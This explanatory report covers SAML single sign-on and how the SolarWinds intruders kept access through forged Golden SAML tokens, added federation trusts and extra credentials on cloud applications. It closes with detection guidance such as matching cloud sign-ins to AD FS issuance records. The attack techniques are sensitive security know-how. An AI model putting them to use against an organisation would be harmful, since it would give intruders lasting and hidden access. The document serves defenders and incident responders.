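# Removing intruders from single sign-on systems: forged SAML tokens and federation trust after SolarWinds

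## How single sign-on lets one system vouch for users to many others

Single sign-on lets a person sign in to one system and then use many other services without signing in to each. The system that checks the user's identity and confirms it to the other services is the identity provider. A service that accepts this confirmation instead of checking users itself is a relying service. A large organisation may use one identity provider for its email, file storage, payroll and software repositories. Employees then remember one password, and an administrator closes one account when somebody leaves.

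Single sign-on also concentrates risk, because whoever controls the identity provider can enter the services that rely on it as any user. In 2020, Russian intelligence did this at some of the organisations it had reached through SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. Such access does not depend on anyone's password, so changing passwords does not end it.

Many identity providers and relying services communicate through SAML, the Security Assertion Markup Language, which the standards organisation OASIS maintains. OASIS's introduction to the standard, *Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) V2.0 Technical Overview* (2008), traces the need for SAML to a limit of web browsers. A website remembers a signed-in user with a cookie, a small record in the browser, and browsers never send one internet domain's cookies to another. Vendors had built their own workarounds, but these helped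 little when two companies had bought different products, and SAML gave vendors a common format.

### One sign-in, step by step

Suppose an employee opens a cloud service in a browser and has no current session there. In the most common sequence, as OASIS sets it out:

1. The service finds no session and redirects the browser to the identity provider, along with a short authentication request.
2. The identity provider looks for a session of its own with this user. If the employee signed in an hour ago to reach some other service, that session may be enough and no prompt appears. Otherwise the identity provider asks for a password and any second proof the organisation requires, such as a code from a phone.
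3. The identity provider creates a SAML token (also called an assertion), a signed XML statement of who the user is and how they signed in. It returns the token to the browser in a hidden field of a web form.
4. A script submits the form to the relying service, usually without the employee noticing.
5. The relying service checks the signature, reads the contents and opens a session.
6. The service decides whether this employee may have the page they asked for, and if so delivers it.

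If the employee typed a password, it was on the identity provider's page. The relying service checked a signature and never saw the password. In this sequence, the browser carried every message between the two systems, so they did not contact each other directly.

Such arrangements are generally called federation. The US standards institute NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define it as a process in which the relying service authenticates a user without directly verifying the user's password, device or other proof. NIST adds that because the service takes no part in the sign-in, it cannot determine how strong the sign-in was and has to rely on the identity provider's report.

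Sign-in can also start at the identity provider. The employee clicks a link in a menu on the provider's site, and the service receives a token without having sent a request to match it against. NIST defines three levels of assurance for federation, and at the upper two it requires every sign-in to begin at the relying service, as one protection against forged or captured tokens.

### What a token contains and what Microsoft 365 checks

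OASIS prints a sample token for an imaginary sign-in on 5 December 2004. Its main parts are these:

| Part | What it records | Value in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The identity provider that created the token | The example identity provider |
| Subject | The user | A temporary identifier |
| Validity period | When a service may accept the token | 09:17:05 to 09:27:05 |
| Audience | The relying service the token is for | The example service |
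| Sign-in details | How and when the user signed in | By password over a protected connection, at 09:22:00 |
| Signature | Proof of origin and integrity | Omitted from the printed sample |

The sample is a bearer token, so the service will accept it from anyone who presents it, provided the other conditions hold. The ten-minute validity period limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but it does not stop someone who can make new ones.

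A token may also carry claims, which are further pieces of information about the user, such as membership of a group. One claim is especially important here. When a user has passed multi-factor authentication (MFA), meaning a password plus some second proof, the identity provider can add a line recording the fact. Mandiant's *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against APT29*, a white paper from the security company that uncovered the 2020 campaign, reproduces this claim, and it is a single line of text. (APT29 is the company's name for the Russian group.)

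Mandiant lists six things that Microsoft 365, Microsoft's suite of cloud email and office services, does with a token before letting the user in. They come in no particular order:

- It verifies that the signature is valid and comes from a known key pair.
- It verifies that the token has the proper structure and complies with the standard.
- It verifies that the token has not expired.
- It verifies that the issuer is one it expects.
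- It verifies that the user's unique identifier, the ImmutableID, matches a user in Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service.
- It applies the organisation's conditional access policies, if there are any. These are rules about who may sign in and under what circumstances.

Only the signature depends on a secret. The token format is public, and anybody can write a plausible time and issuer into a file. Any signed-in user of the organisation's directory can look up everyone else's ImmutableID. A token that claims MFA took place will satisfy a conditional access policy that requires MFA. Editing a token does not change the network address a sign-in comes from, so a policy that restricts sign-ins to certain addresses still applies. Mandiant concludes that somebody with the signing key and a list of ImmutableIDs could produce acceptable tokens for any user in the organisation, regardless of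 later password resets. This technique is known as Golden SAML.

### Signing keys and certificates

The signature relies on public-key cryptography. The identity provider has two linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. To sign a token, its software reduces the text to a short fingerprint called a hash, then calculates the signature from the hash and the private key. The relying service computes the hash again from the token it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. If anyone has altered even one character, the hash differs and the test fails. Sharing the public key is safe because it can check signatures but offers no practical way to make them. A passed test shows that somebody applied the matching private key to exactly this text, but not who did, so an intruder who copies the private key can produce signatures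 that pass too.

An identity provider signs SAML tokens with a private key called the token-signing key. It distributes the matching public key in the token-signing certificate, a file in a standard format that also lists its owner and validity dates. People in the field often refer to a stolen token-signing certificate, as Mandiant sometimes does, but they mean the private key, since the certificate is public. Microsoft's *Token-Signing Certificates* describes the key pair as "the most important validation mechanism of any federated partnership".

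The identity provider at the centre of the 2020 intrusions was usually Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), a Microsoft product that organisations run on their own servers. By default, AD FS generates its own token-signing certificate, valid for one year, and replaces it automatically. If an organisation runs several AD FS servers together, they all sign with the same key. AD FS encrypts the key, and by default only domain administrators and the account that runs AD FS can read the value needed to decrypt it. For more protection, some organisations keep the key in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that signs without letting the key be copied out.

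A stolen token expires after ten minutes, but a stolen signing key stays useful for as long as relying services accept its one-year certificate. If the theft goes unnoticed, nobody has a reason to replace the certificate early.

### Federation trusts

A valid signature is useful to a relying service only if the service knows whose key to expect. A federation trust configures the service to accept tokens signed by a named outside identity provider. Microsoft explains that to create a trust between Entra ID and an organisation's own identity provider, the two sides exchange network addresses, token-signing certificates and other configuration data. Entra ID then sends the organisation's users to the identity provider's address to sign in, and validates the tokens they bring back.

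Both ends keep a record of the arrangement. In the terms defined by Microsoft's *Understanding Key AD FS Concepts*, the identity provider's end holds a "relying party trust" for each service it issues tokens to, and the receiving end holds a "claims provider trust" for each organisation whose users it admits. The receiving end's record is more sensitive because it determines which keys that end accepts. Anyone who can edit it can add their own identity provider without stealing a key from the real one.

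NIST permits administrators to exchange keys by hand, or to configure the relying service with an address from which it fetches the identity provider's current public key. The second method makes changing keys much easier, because the identity provider publishes the new key and the services fetch it. With manual exchange, someone has to update the key at every relying service.

### Credentials that outlast the sign-in

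Once Entra ID accepts a SAML token, it issues credentials of its own. An access token is a short-lived pass that a program presents to a particular service, such as a mailbox. Entra ID also issues a refresh token, a long-lived credential that lets a signed-in user or program get new access without signing in again. This is why a mail program on a phone can run for weeks without asking for a password.

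According to Microsoft, refresh tokens last 90 days by default, or 24 hours for certain browser applications and for applications that sign users in with a one-time passcode sent by email. Each use produces a new refresh token, and the old one remains valid until it expires or someone revokes it. Each token is tied to a user and a program, not to one service, so a single token can be used to get access to everything that user and program may reach.

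Refresh tokens remain valid when a user's password expires. If the user changes the password, this cancels the tokens that came from password sign-ins, but not those from other kinds of sign-in or those issued to "confidential clients", which are typically server programs that can keep their own credentials secret. An administrator who resets the password through the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre cancels these remaining tokens too, but a reset through the Azure portal leaves them valid. An administrator can reliably cancel all of a user's refresh tokens by revoking them explicitly.

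Applications also sign in under their own identities. A service principal is the identity an application uses to act in a Microsoft cloud tenant, which is one organisation's separate portion of the cloud. Microsoft gives the example of a personnel application that one company develops and two others use. The application has a single definition, in the developer's tenant, and a service principal in each of the three tenants, which governs what the application may do there. Administrators can give an application secrets or certificates to prove its identity. No person is present at such a sign-in, so the system cannot ask for a second factor, and resetting every employee's password does not change the application's credentials. An application's permissions can be broad; Mandiant mentions applications allowed to read email, or to send it as any user.

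### Active Directory, AD FS and Entra ID in one organisation

Most of these components are found together in what Microsoft calls a hybrid organisation, which runs its own servers and also uses the cloud. Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of users, computers and permissions for an organisation's own servers, runs on machines called domain controllers. Entra ID is its cloud counterpart. Microsoft called it Azure Active Directory until 2023, so documents from the time of the SolarWinds intrusions use that name or Azure AD. Synchronisation software copies accounts from Active Directory into Entra ID, so each employee has an account in both.

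Something still has to check the employee's password when they open a cloud service. Microsoft offers several ways to do it:

- With password hash synchronisation, Entra ID holds a scrambled form of each password and does the checking itself. The organisation's own servers play no part at the moment of sign-in.
- With pass-through authentication, the employee types the password on Entra ID's page, and a small program on the organisation's servers checks it against Active Directory.
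- With federation, Entra ID sends the employee to AD FS or a similar product and accepts the signed token that results.
- With certificate-based authentication, the employee presents a personal certificate to Entra ID in place of a password.

Microsoft says that under federation, all user authentication takes place on the organisation's premises. AD FS checks the employee against Active Directory and signs a token. Entra ID validates that token and issues access and refresh tokens for Microsoft 365. Entra ID is thus a relying service to AD FS and an identity provider to the cloud applications behind it. AD FS may also serve other companies' cloud applications directly, each of which is then separately set up to trust the same signing key.

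Organisations chose federation largely to keep control of their own sign-ins. Microsoft now recommends password hash synchronisation instead where possible, mainly because federation stops working when the organisation's own servers do. Microsoft's *AD FS Overview* also urges customers to migrate to Entra ID rather than upgrade to the latest AD FS.

In the hybrid arrangement, the cloud accepts what the organisation's own servers sign, so an intruder who starts on those servers can move into the cloud. Mandiant warns that no formal security boundary separates the servers from the cloud, and that AD FS servers belong in Tier 0, the group of systems that give whoever controls them control of every identity. Domain controllers also belong to this group.

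The US National Security Agency's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (December 2020) makes the same point in terms that apply to any vendor's products. It describes the intruders' techniques as an abuse of trust and says they do not by themselves reveal a flaw in the design of federation, SAML or the identity services. According to the agency, the security of federation depends directly on the on-premises components that authenticate users, assign their privileges and sign SAML tokens. An intruder who compromises any one of these components can exploit the trust that cloud services place in it to gain unauthorised access.

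## How the SolarWinds intruders kept access through the sign-on system

The intruders' main route to those on-premises components was Orion, SolarWinds' network-management product. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, dates the first break-in at SolarWinds to as early as January 2019, citing the company's chief executive. The intruders first inserted test code into Orion. In February 2020 they put a backdoor, a hidden program that gives an outsider remote access, into a file that SolarWinds then shipped in its updates from late March to early June. The file carried SolarWinds' genuine signature, so customers had no obvious reason to distrust it.

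After installation, the backdoor stayed dormant for about two weeks. It then collected information about the system it was on and sent it to the intruders, who decided whether to go further. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, the main alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains that Orion made a good starting point because administrators commonly gave it sweeping privileges so that it could monitor the whole network. An intruder who controlled the Orion server could use its accounts anywhere on the network that accepted them.

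CISA's investigators found that in some cases the intruders had also got in by guessing passwords, trying common passwords against many accounts, or using badly secured administrator credentials through remote access services. They also looked into incidents with signs of SAML token abuse where they had not identified a compromised copy of Orion. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2021), told senators in *Strengthening the Nation’s Cybersecurity* that the intruders may have used up to a dozen means of entry within a year. CISA also relays a case from the security company Volexity that resembles token forgery. The intruders had stolen a secret key from the victim and used it to make a cookie that got them past MFA on its webmail.

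FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, discovered the campaign in November 2020 after finding a breach of its own network, and it became public in December. On 13 December CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect affected copies of Orion. By 15 December a group of companies had redirected the internet domain that the backdoor contacted, which disabled the backdoor everywhere. CISA warned that this would not remove intruders who had already switched to other channels. Smith estimated that the intruders had had an open backdoor into some networks for six to nine months.

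On 15 April 2021 the US government formally attributed the intrusion to the SVR, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. US intelligence agencies had high confidence in the attribution, according to the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021). Mandiant had tracked the intruders as a separate, unnamed group, which it merged into APT29 a year later.

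### How many organisations the intruders reached

According to GAO, SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update and that the intruders compromised fewer than 100 of them, or under 1 per cent. The White House gives a similar figure for exposure, saying the SVR could have spied on or disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems.

The total number of victims is harder to establish because it includes organisations that the intruders entered by other means. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, a White House cybersecurity official, put the total at about 100 private companies and nine federal agencies. According to ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, CISA's acting director at the time, Brandon Wales, said that nearly a third of the victims had never used SolarWinds software. An organisation could also have installed the tampered Orion update without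 the intruders pursuing it further.

Microsoft notified 60 of its customers that the intruders had compromised them and probably seen their data. Half were information and communication technology companies. The others included government agencies and their contractors, think tanks and universities. The intruders also got into Microsoft, where they viewed source code and in a few cases copied it.

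Once inside a network, the intruders could use the sign-on system to keep their access without relying on Orion. They copied token-signing keys, added federation trusts, and added new credentials to existing applications.

### A stolen token-signing key

An intruder needs considerable privileges in the organisation's own network to copy the key from AD FS. CISA says the SVR's operators used "escalated Active Directory privileges". Domain administrator rights are sufficient but not necessary. According to Mandiant, an intruder needs only to be able to connect to an AD FS server and control either the account that runs AD FS or one with administrator rights on that server. An organisation that guards its domain controllers well could therefore still lose the key through an administrator account on a server it regards as ordinary, which is part of the reason for treating AD FS servers as Tier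 0.

Tokens forged with the key work on any service that trusts it, not only Microsoft 365. Microsoft warned in *Important steps for customers to protect themselves from recent nation-state cyberattacks* (2020), published on the day of CISA's order, that such tokens work against on-premises systems and any vendor's cloud services. CISA's examples of services that organisations commonly connect in this way are hosted email, file storage, business intelligence, travel booking and timecards. A forged token can also give the intruder higher privileges than before. According to *Forge Web Credentials* (2020), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intrusion techniques, a token in the name of a highly privileged account may give the intruder administrator rights in Entra ID.

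The intruder can impersonate only accounts that have an ImmutableID, because a forged token must match it. An account that exists only in the cloud normally doesn't need one.

The intruder can sign tokens on any computer with the copied key, so the organisation has to make the relying services stop accepting that key. Removing the malware, resetting passwords and repairing the AD FS server leave the intruder's copy intact. In Entra ID, replacing the key once may not be enough, because the old certificate can remain alongside the new one.

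Reiner (2017) published the technique in *Golden SAML* on 21 November 2017, three years before the SVR used it. The article was written for CyberArk, a company that sells tools for protecting privileged accounts. The name refers to the "golden ticket", an older method in which an intruder steals the key that signs Active Directory's sign-in tickets and uses it to forge them. Reiner applied the same reasoning to federation. Whoever holds the signing key can choose the username, permissions and validity period in a SAML token, and in some cases can sign in as a user who does not exist in the application.

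Reiner demonstrated the attack with AD FS as the identity provider and Amazon's cloud as the relying service. Reiner already noted that forged tokens work from practically anywhere, even after a password change or with two-factor authentication enabled. Reiner also wrote that the signing key does not renew automatically, but AD FS renews it by default.

CyberArk did not present this as a software vulnerability, because the attacker must first take control of the identity provider. In Threatpost's report on the publication, *SAML Post-Intrusion Attack Mirrors ‘Golden Ticket’*, Reiner's colleague Doron Naim said nobody was to blame but SAML users needed to know about the problem. Microsoft also did not consider it a vulnerability, but it is disputed whether the company had known of the danger earlier and should have acted.

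### An added federation trust

An intruder who cannot get the organisation's signing key can try to make the relying service accept a different key. The NSA described this as a fallback in the full version of its December 2020 advisory. Schneier, in *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*, quotes the summary, in which actors who fail to obtain an on-premises key try to gain enough privilege in the cloud tenant to add a malicious trust.

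Mandiant says this requires an Entra ID account with the Global Administrator or Hybrid Identity Administrator role. Intruders can often reach such an account from the organisation's own network, because many organisations give powerful cloud roles to accounts synchronised from Active Directory. Mandiant has seen attackers search Active Directory for these accounts and then target their credentials.

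The intruder can make this change in two ways. They may register a new internet domain in the tenant and set their own identity provider to authenticate its users. Or they may add a second token-signing certificate, whose private key they hold, to the settings of the organisation's existing domain. With the second method, the list of domains does not change.

According to Mandiant, Entra ID accepts a token from any federated domain in a tenant for users of all the tenant's other federated domains. An intruder who adds one domain with a false identity provider therefore gets much the same access to Microsoft 365 as with the stolen key, including the ability to claim that a user passed MFA. This access does not extend to other companies' services that trust the organisation's AD FS directly, because those services have separate trust settings.

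CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* describes a similar change to the organisation's own AD FS. Instead of extracting the key, an intruder with administrator access to AD FS can add another AD FS system as a trusted source. CISA's main alert warns that users can then be authenticated outside the organisation's known infrastructure, where the legitimate owner may not see it.

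An added trust survives password resets for the same reason a stolen key does. Replacing the organisation's signing key or moving it into an HSM would not remove the trust either, because the intruder never used that key. If the intruder changed the settings in Entra ID, even a complete rebuild of Active Directory and AD FS would leave the false trust in the cloud.

### Credentials added to existing applications

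An intruder with a stolen signing key or an added federation trust can sign in as a user. The SolarWinds intruders also gained access as applications, by adding their own secrets or certificates to applications and service principals that the victims already used.

To add their credential to an application, the intruders needed an account that could manage applications. Mandiant found that they often targeted holders of the Application Administrator role, which carries complete control over applications in Entra ID. The NSA summary that Schneier quotes describes using a compromised global administrator account for the same purpose. The intruders searched the tenant for applications that already had sensitive permissions, such as reading mail and files, then added their credential to a suitable one.

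Mandiant gives the example of a backup application, which needs permission to read all the mail in the tenant. An intruder who adds a second secret to the application can read all the mail too. The application keeps making backups with its original secret, so its owners have no fault to investigate.

This access is narrower than what a forged token gives, because the intruder can do only what the application is permitted to do, but that is often enough for espionage. CISA adds that such access leaves little evidence, and that only some Microsoft 365 licences at the time included records of individual mailbox access.

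Password resets and MFA do not affect an application's sign-in. Replacing the signing key and removing false trusts do not help either, because the sign-in doesn't use a SAML token. Even if an organisation gave up federation and checked all its passwords in the cloud, an intruder could still read its mail through the backup application until someone found and deleted the additional credential.

Mandiant also saw APT29 and other attackers stay in Microsoft 365 by changing the permissions on mailbox folders so that any user in the organisation could read them, using a role that lets one account act as the owner of any mailbox, and entering through cloud service providers that administered the victim's tenant.

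### CISA's four stages from forged token to mailbox

The methods work well in combination. Microsoft divided the intruders' activity in the cloud into four stages, starting from the point at which they control the on-premises identity provider, and CISA used the same division in its advice to defenders:

1. The intruder forges a SAML token that cloud services accept because they trust the organisation's identity provider.
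2. The intruder uses the token to enter Entra ID as a privileged user and change its configuration, typically by adding a credential to an existing service principal.
3. The intruder signs in as that application with the new credential and receives an access token carrying the application's permissions.
4. From outside the organisation, the intruder uses the access token to collect data through Microsoft Graph, the interface by which programs read and change data in Microsoft 365. Often the data was email.

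The intruder needs the forged token only to get administrator rights in the cloud. After stage 2, the application's credential provides continuing access, so replacing the signing key at that point stops stage 1 but not stages 3 and 4.

According to CISA, the first stage is unnecessary when the intruder already has a credential that works directly in the cloud. In some cases the intruders also added the permissions they wanted to an application that lacked them. In others they created a new application or service principal, used it to change an existing one, and then deleted the new one. CISA suggests that this added a layer of indirection. An investigator reviewing the current list of applications would not find the one that made the change.

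The intruders chose some mailboxes with the victims' response in mind. CISA saw them target the email of key personnel, including IT staff and incident responders. If an organisation used email to plan how to remove the intruders, they might have been able to read the plan.

### Why a token forged on day 11 passes after a reset on day 10

Suppose that on day 0 an intruder copies an organisation's token-signing key, together with a list of every user's ImmutableID. On day 10 the organisation, having found malware, removes it and resets all passwords. It has required MFA for Microsoft 365 throughout. On day 11 the intruder, now working from a computer elsewhere, writes a token in the name of an employee who administers cloud applications, and presents it to Microsoft 365. The service carries out its checks:

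| Check | The forged token on day 11 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature from a known key pair | The intruder signed it with the copied key. Nobody has replaced that key, so the service still holds the matching public half. | Pass |
| Proper structure | It follows the published SAML standard. | Pass |
| Not expired | The intruder dated it a moment ago and made it valid for an hour, a usual period. | Pass |
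| Expected issuer | It names the organisation's own AD FS service. | Pass |
| ImmutableID matches a user | The identifier comes from the list copied on day 0. The reset changed the employee's password but not this identifier. | Pass |
| Conditional access | The policy requires MFA, and the token contains the line stating that the employee completed it. | Pass |

Nothing in the table involves a password. In a genuine sign-in, AD FS checks the employee's new password before signing the token, so the reset keeps out anyone who knows only the old one. The forger skips that check, and Microsoft 365 does not verify with AD FS that it took place.

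The MFA requirement fails in the same way. The employee's phone receives no prompt on day 11, but Microsoft 365 accepts the signed statement that the employee completed MFA. Stronger factors would not help, because the intruder could forge the same statement whether employees used text messages or hardware keys.

Tighter limits on the age of tokens would not help much either, because somebody with the key can generate a new token whenever they need one. Reiner found that Amazon's cloud rejected any token generated more than five minutes earlier, regardless of the token's expiry time.

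A conditional access rule on network addresses could have changed the outcome by forcing the intruder to route the connection through the organisation's own network. The intruder's list from day 0 would also lack anyone hired later. To look up a new employee's identifier, the intruder would need a working account in the directory, and the password reset might have removed that access. Without an address rule, the administrator in the example would still be unprotected, because the gap in the list affects only new employees.

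Once Entra ID accepts the forged token on day 11, it issues its own access and refresh tokens to the intruder. If the organisation learns of the theft and replaces the signing key the next morning, day 12, the intruder can no longer forge acceptable tokens but can keep using the refresh token until somebody revokes it. Because the employee administers applications, the intruder may also have added a credential to one of them on day 11. That credential would remain after the key was replaced and the refresh token revoked.

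### How often the intruders used each method

The intruders did not follow the full sequence at every victim. Mandiant saw them move from the victim's own network to Microsoft 365 in "some, but not all" of the intrusions it could observe. Microsoft's *Customer Guidance on Recent Nation-State Cyber Attacks* (2020) lists the group's techniques but cautions that they "aren't present in every attack". Smith told the Senate that Microsoft knew of victims where the intruders had stayed entirely on premises.

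Smith testified that the intruders had generated SAML tokens, the method that used the stolen key, in 15 per cent of cases among the victims Microsoft had identified. Fifteen per cent of the 60 customers it had notified is about nine organisations. In the other 85 per cent of cases, the intruders had used "a variety of other methods" to obtain the credentials they needed for Office 365 (now Microsoft 365).

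This is the best available number, but Microsoft could observe only the traffic between victims and its own cloud services. It could not see inside the victims' networks or other companies' clouds, where a forged token might work equally well. Smith acknowledged that concentrating on the identified victims would introduce a selection bias. Microsoft may also have missed some forged tokens among the customers it did examine, because they are hard to tell from genuine ones. It also had an interest in showing that the technique was rare, because it makes AD FS.

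The company used the figure to argue, in written answers printed in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Questions for the Record* (2021), that organisations should not put defences against Golden SAML first. It reasoned that an attacker who could use the technique already had administrator rights in the network, and so had many alternatives. This argument is reasonable for prevention but less relevant to removing an intruder who has already held such rights. A defender who skips the signing key because most intruders left it alone would fail to remove one who had taken it.

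ProPublica reported in 2024 that the intruders had used the technique to take data from several federal agencies, including the National Institutes of Health and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile. They had also used it to compromise dozens of email accounts at the Treasury Department, including those of its most senior officials.

There is less evidence that the intruders added federation trusts. CISA reports that Microsoft had seen them do so, and says it "believes" a threat actor used the technique in one incident to which CISA responded. Mandiant describes an earlier investigation of suspected APT29 activity in which someone connected to a victim's tenant and configured a new domain under the attacker's control. The technique almost certainly works, but these accounts don't show that it was common in 2020.

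The evidence is firmer that the intruders added credentials to applications. CISA states without qualification that it observed them doing this to existing service principals, and Mandiant describes the same thing from its own investigations, including the permissions the chosen applications had. Neither says how many cases involved this technique. Smith's 15 per cent can't be used to estimate that number, because it measures only how the intruders got into Office 365.

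Microsoft and the NSA also disagree about whether anyone had used Golden SAML before this campaign. Microsoft told the senators that there was no evidence of an earlier real attack. The NSA summary states that actors had known and used the forgery technique since at least 2017, but it names no incident from that time, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Earlier attacks could have gone unnoticed because the technique leaves little evidence. An intelligence agency might well know of cases that a software company does not, but the public record does not settle the matter.

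By the end of 2020, attackers were also using the technique beyond AD FS and SolarWinds victims. On 7 December, a few days before the SolarWinds disclosure, the NSA reported that attackers were exploiting a previously unknown flaw in VMware's identity products to forge tokens and reach protected data.

It is also unclear whether the SVR lost all the access it gained in 2020. GAO wrote in January 2022 that CISA's work with the affected agencies had given some confidence that the intruders were gone, but that they might still have undiscovered access to agency and private company networks.

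## Finding out whether the sign-on system has been compromised

An organisation that suspects this kind of access has to investigate it using systems the intruder may control. Microsoft's advice for incident responders, published during the SolarWinds investigation, is to secure communications first and then look for the intruder. Between these steps, investigators need to map which services trust which identity providers so that they know whose logs to search.

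### Communications the intruder cannot read

The SolarWinds intruders targeted the mailboxes of incident responders, so the investigation needs accounts and channels that don't depend on the suspect identity provider. Microsoft suggests ordinary phone calls, conference lines outside the company's systems and end-to-end encrypted messaging. For documents and shared work, many of its customers created a new Microsoft 365 tenant, with accounts only for the people involved and no trusts with outside applications or suppliers. Those accounts must not sign in through the old AD FS, because a forged token would then open them too. Microsoft recommends keeping all discussion of the incident on these channels until the organisation is confident the intruder has gone, so that the eviction comes as a surprise.

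CISA asks for a written plan that staff receive by a separate channel. It should include a call tree for urgent contacts and decisions, and guidance on what to tell partners and the press. It should also set out what normal business may continue on the suspect network. Some must continue, because the intruder might be alerted if the IT department suddenly stopped using email.

### A map of identity providers and the services that trust them

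An intruder who wants to forge tokens collects a list of the services that will accept them, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and mitigating Active Directory compromises*. Six agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) wrote this guidance and published it on 26 September 2024. Golden SAML is one of the 17 techniques it covers.

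Defenders need at least as good a list as the intruder's. A useful map records:

- each identity provider, the servers it runs on and the certificate it currently signs with
- each service that accepts its tokens, including other companies' clouds, and the certificate that service expects
- each federated domain in Entra ID, and each outside identity provider that AD FS itself accepts
- each application that can read mail or files or change the directory, with its credentials and its owner
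- the sign-in records that each of these systems keeps, and for how long

Investigators should build the map from the live settings at both ends of each trust, because the documentation won't include anything the intruder added. They should compare certificates as well as names. *Understanding "Solorigate"'s Identity IOCs* (Weinert, 2020), Microsoft's account of what it had seen, reports that the intruders imitated the names of existing federation servers. In its example, the only difference is a letter O in place of a zero.

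AD FS's settings can be out of date too. In *The ‘Ghost’ in the Database*, Mathew (2026) describes an organisation that Mandiant was testing, where administrators had replaced the signing certificate by hand. AD FS was signing with the new certificate while its configuration database still listed the expired one. Mathew advises checking the configuration, the server's certificate store and the published federation details against each other.

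### Why a forged token looks like a normal sign-in

A genuine federated sign-in normally leaves records in three places. A domain controller records that it checked the employee's credentials, AD FS records that it issued a token, and the cloud service records that it accepted it.

In the earlier example, only the cloud service has a record of the token forged on day 11. Entra ID logs an administrator signing in through federation, with MFA satisfied by a claim in the token. Mathew confirms that an accepted forgery appears there as a standard federated sign-in. AD FS has no record of the sign-in because it took no part in it, so someone who reads only one of the two logs will not see that anything is wrong.

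The strongest test is therefore to match each cloud sign-in to the identity provider's record of issuing a token. CISA, Microsoft, Mandiant and the Five Eyes agencies all recommend this. For each sign-in in which a service accepted a new SAML token, investigators check whether AD FS logged issuing a token to that user, for that service, at about that time. AD FS logs event 1200 when it issues a token and event 1202 when it validates a credential. A sign-in without these records may have used a forged token.

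This test is stronger than the others because it doesn't rely on the forger making a mistake. A careful forger can copy the organisation's usual token settings and, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns, imitate the user's normal hours and activity. But to produce a matching issuance record, the forger would have to go back into the organisation's network and tamper with the AD FS logs. If AD FS sends its logs to a separate system as it writes them, the forger would have to break into that system as well.

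### Where matching goes wrong

Matching works only if AD FS was logging the tokens it issued. Windows does not log some of the events in the Five Eyes guidance by default, so an organisation that never turned on that logging has nothing to match against. Investigators also need the logs from every AD FS server. If one server's logs are missing, the genuine sign-ins it handled will look like forgeries.

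Some legitimate cloud sign-ins have no issuance record. A program that renews its access with a refresh token does not go back to AD FS, so investigators have to set renewals aside or trace them to the original sign-in. Clocks on different systems also differ, so investigators have to accept matches within a few minutes, which makes false matches more likely for users who sign in often.

The comparison can also miss an intrusion. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that intruders with enough privileges can set up their own AD FS server to get around common detection methods. If the organisation's AD FS trusts that server, it can accept the intruder's token and issue a genuine one, so the cloud sign-in has a matching record. To catch this, investigators need to check what happened before AD FS issued the token. CISA includes the domain controllers' records in the comparison, and Mathew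 recommends looking for tokens that AD FS issued without any clear sign-in before them. This check is less precise than the main test, because an employee with an open AD FS session can get a new token without entering a password again.

Lost records are the main practical difficulty. Suppose an organisation has 40,000 federated sign-ins a day and loses 0.5 per cent of its issuance records, perhaps because servers restart or the network drops log messages. That leaves 200 genuine sign-ins a day without a match. If the intruder forges one token that day, analysts have 201 unmatched sign-ins to investigate, which takes nearly 17 hours at five minutes each.

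If the organisation improved its log collection and lost only 0.01 per cent of records, it would have four unmatched sign-ins a day. But it cannot recover records it has already lost, and 90 days of past logs would contain about 18,000 unmatched sign-ins. Investigators can start with the most sensitive accounts. If administrators account for 1 per cent of sign-ins, only about two of the 200 unmatched sign-ins each day will be theirs. For privileged accounts, Mathew suggests looking for unexpected network addresses, unusual claims and changes in the browser or program. The SolarWinds intruders also read the mail of people they were interested in, so investigators should also prioritise the accounts of likely targets.

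CISA also describes how an organisation can add its own custom element to the tokens for each service and then look for tokens that lack it or have the wrong one. This cannot reveal forgeries made before the element was added, and an intruder who obtains a recent genuine token could copy the element.

### Odd times and places

Forgers sometimes make mistakes with a token's timing. Among the forged tokens that Microsoft detected in 2020, Weinert lists some that were valid for exactly 3,600 seconds and others for exactly 144,000 seconds (40 hours). Some reached the service at the exact time they were supposedly issued, and others arrived even earlier, whereas a genuine token arrives slightly after it is issued.

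CISA notes that a one-hour validity period is normal, so the 3,600-second tokens were suspicious only because they lacked any fraction of a second. A 40-hour period is more suspicious, but administrators sometimes lengthen the period for a particular service, so investigators should compare it with the identity provider's settings. If a token seems to arrive before it was issued, the AD FS server's clock may simply be fast.

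Customers may also be unable to check these details. Weinert says Microsoft never logs complete tokens and generally keeps its own logs for about 30 days. Microsoft found enough anomalies to be convinced that the tokens were forged, but an organisation searching its own records months later might have neither the tokens nor the times.

If a user signs in from two places too far apart for the time between them, someone else may be using the account. Genuine users who connect through a virtual private network (VPN) also set off alerts for this pattern. The SolarWinds intruders often avoided these alerts by using rented servers in the victim's country and changing IP addresses frequently.

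A user's actions after signing in may be more revealing. CISA gives the example of a personnel department account opening a database of cyber threat intelligence. To spot this, the organisation must know what each account normally does.

### Multi-factor claims with no second factor

Many organisations did not configure AD FS to send an MFA claim, and for them a token containing one may be strong evidence of an intruder. Microsoft explains that if AD FS normally sends the claim, its presence is a weak signal, because every genuine token has it too.

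Where AD FS does send the MFA claim, investigators can check whether the second factor was really used. A genuine claim should have a matching entry in the logs of the identity provider or the MFA product. Weinert also describes tokens with an MFA claim for a sign-in from inside the corporate network, where the organisation did not require MFA.

Entra ID may flag a sign-in from an anonymous network address as risky, then close the alert because a forged claim makes it appear that the user passed MFA. Microsoft therefore tells investigators to review automatically dismissed alerts, especially those involving administrators.

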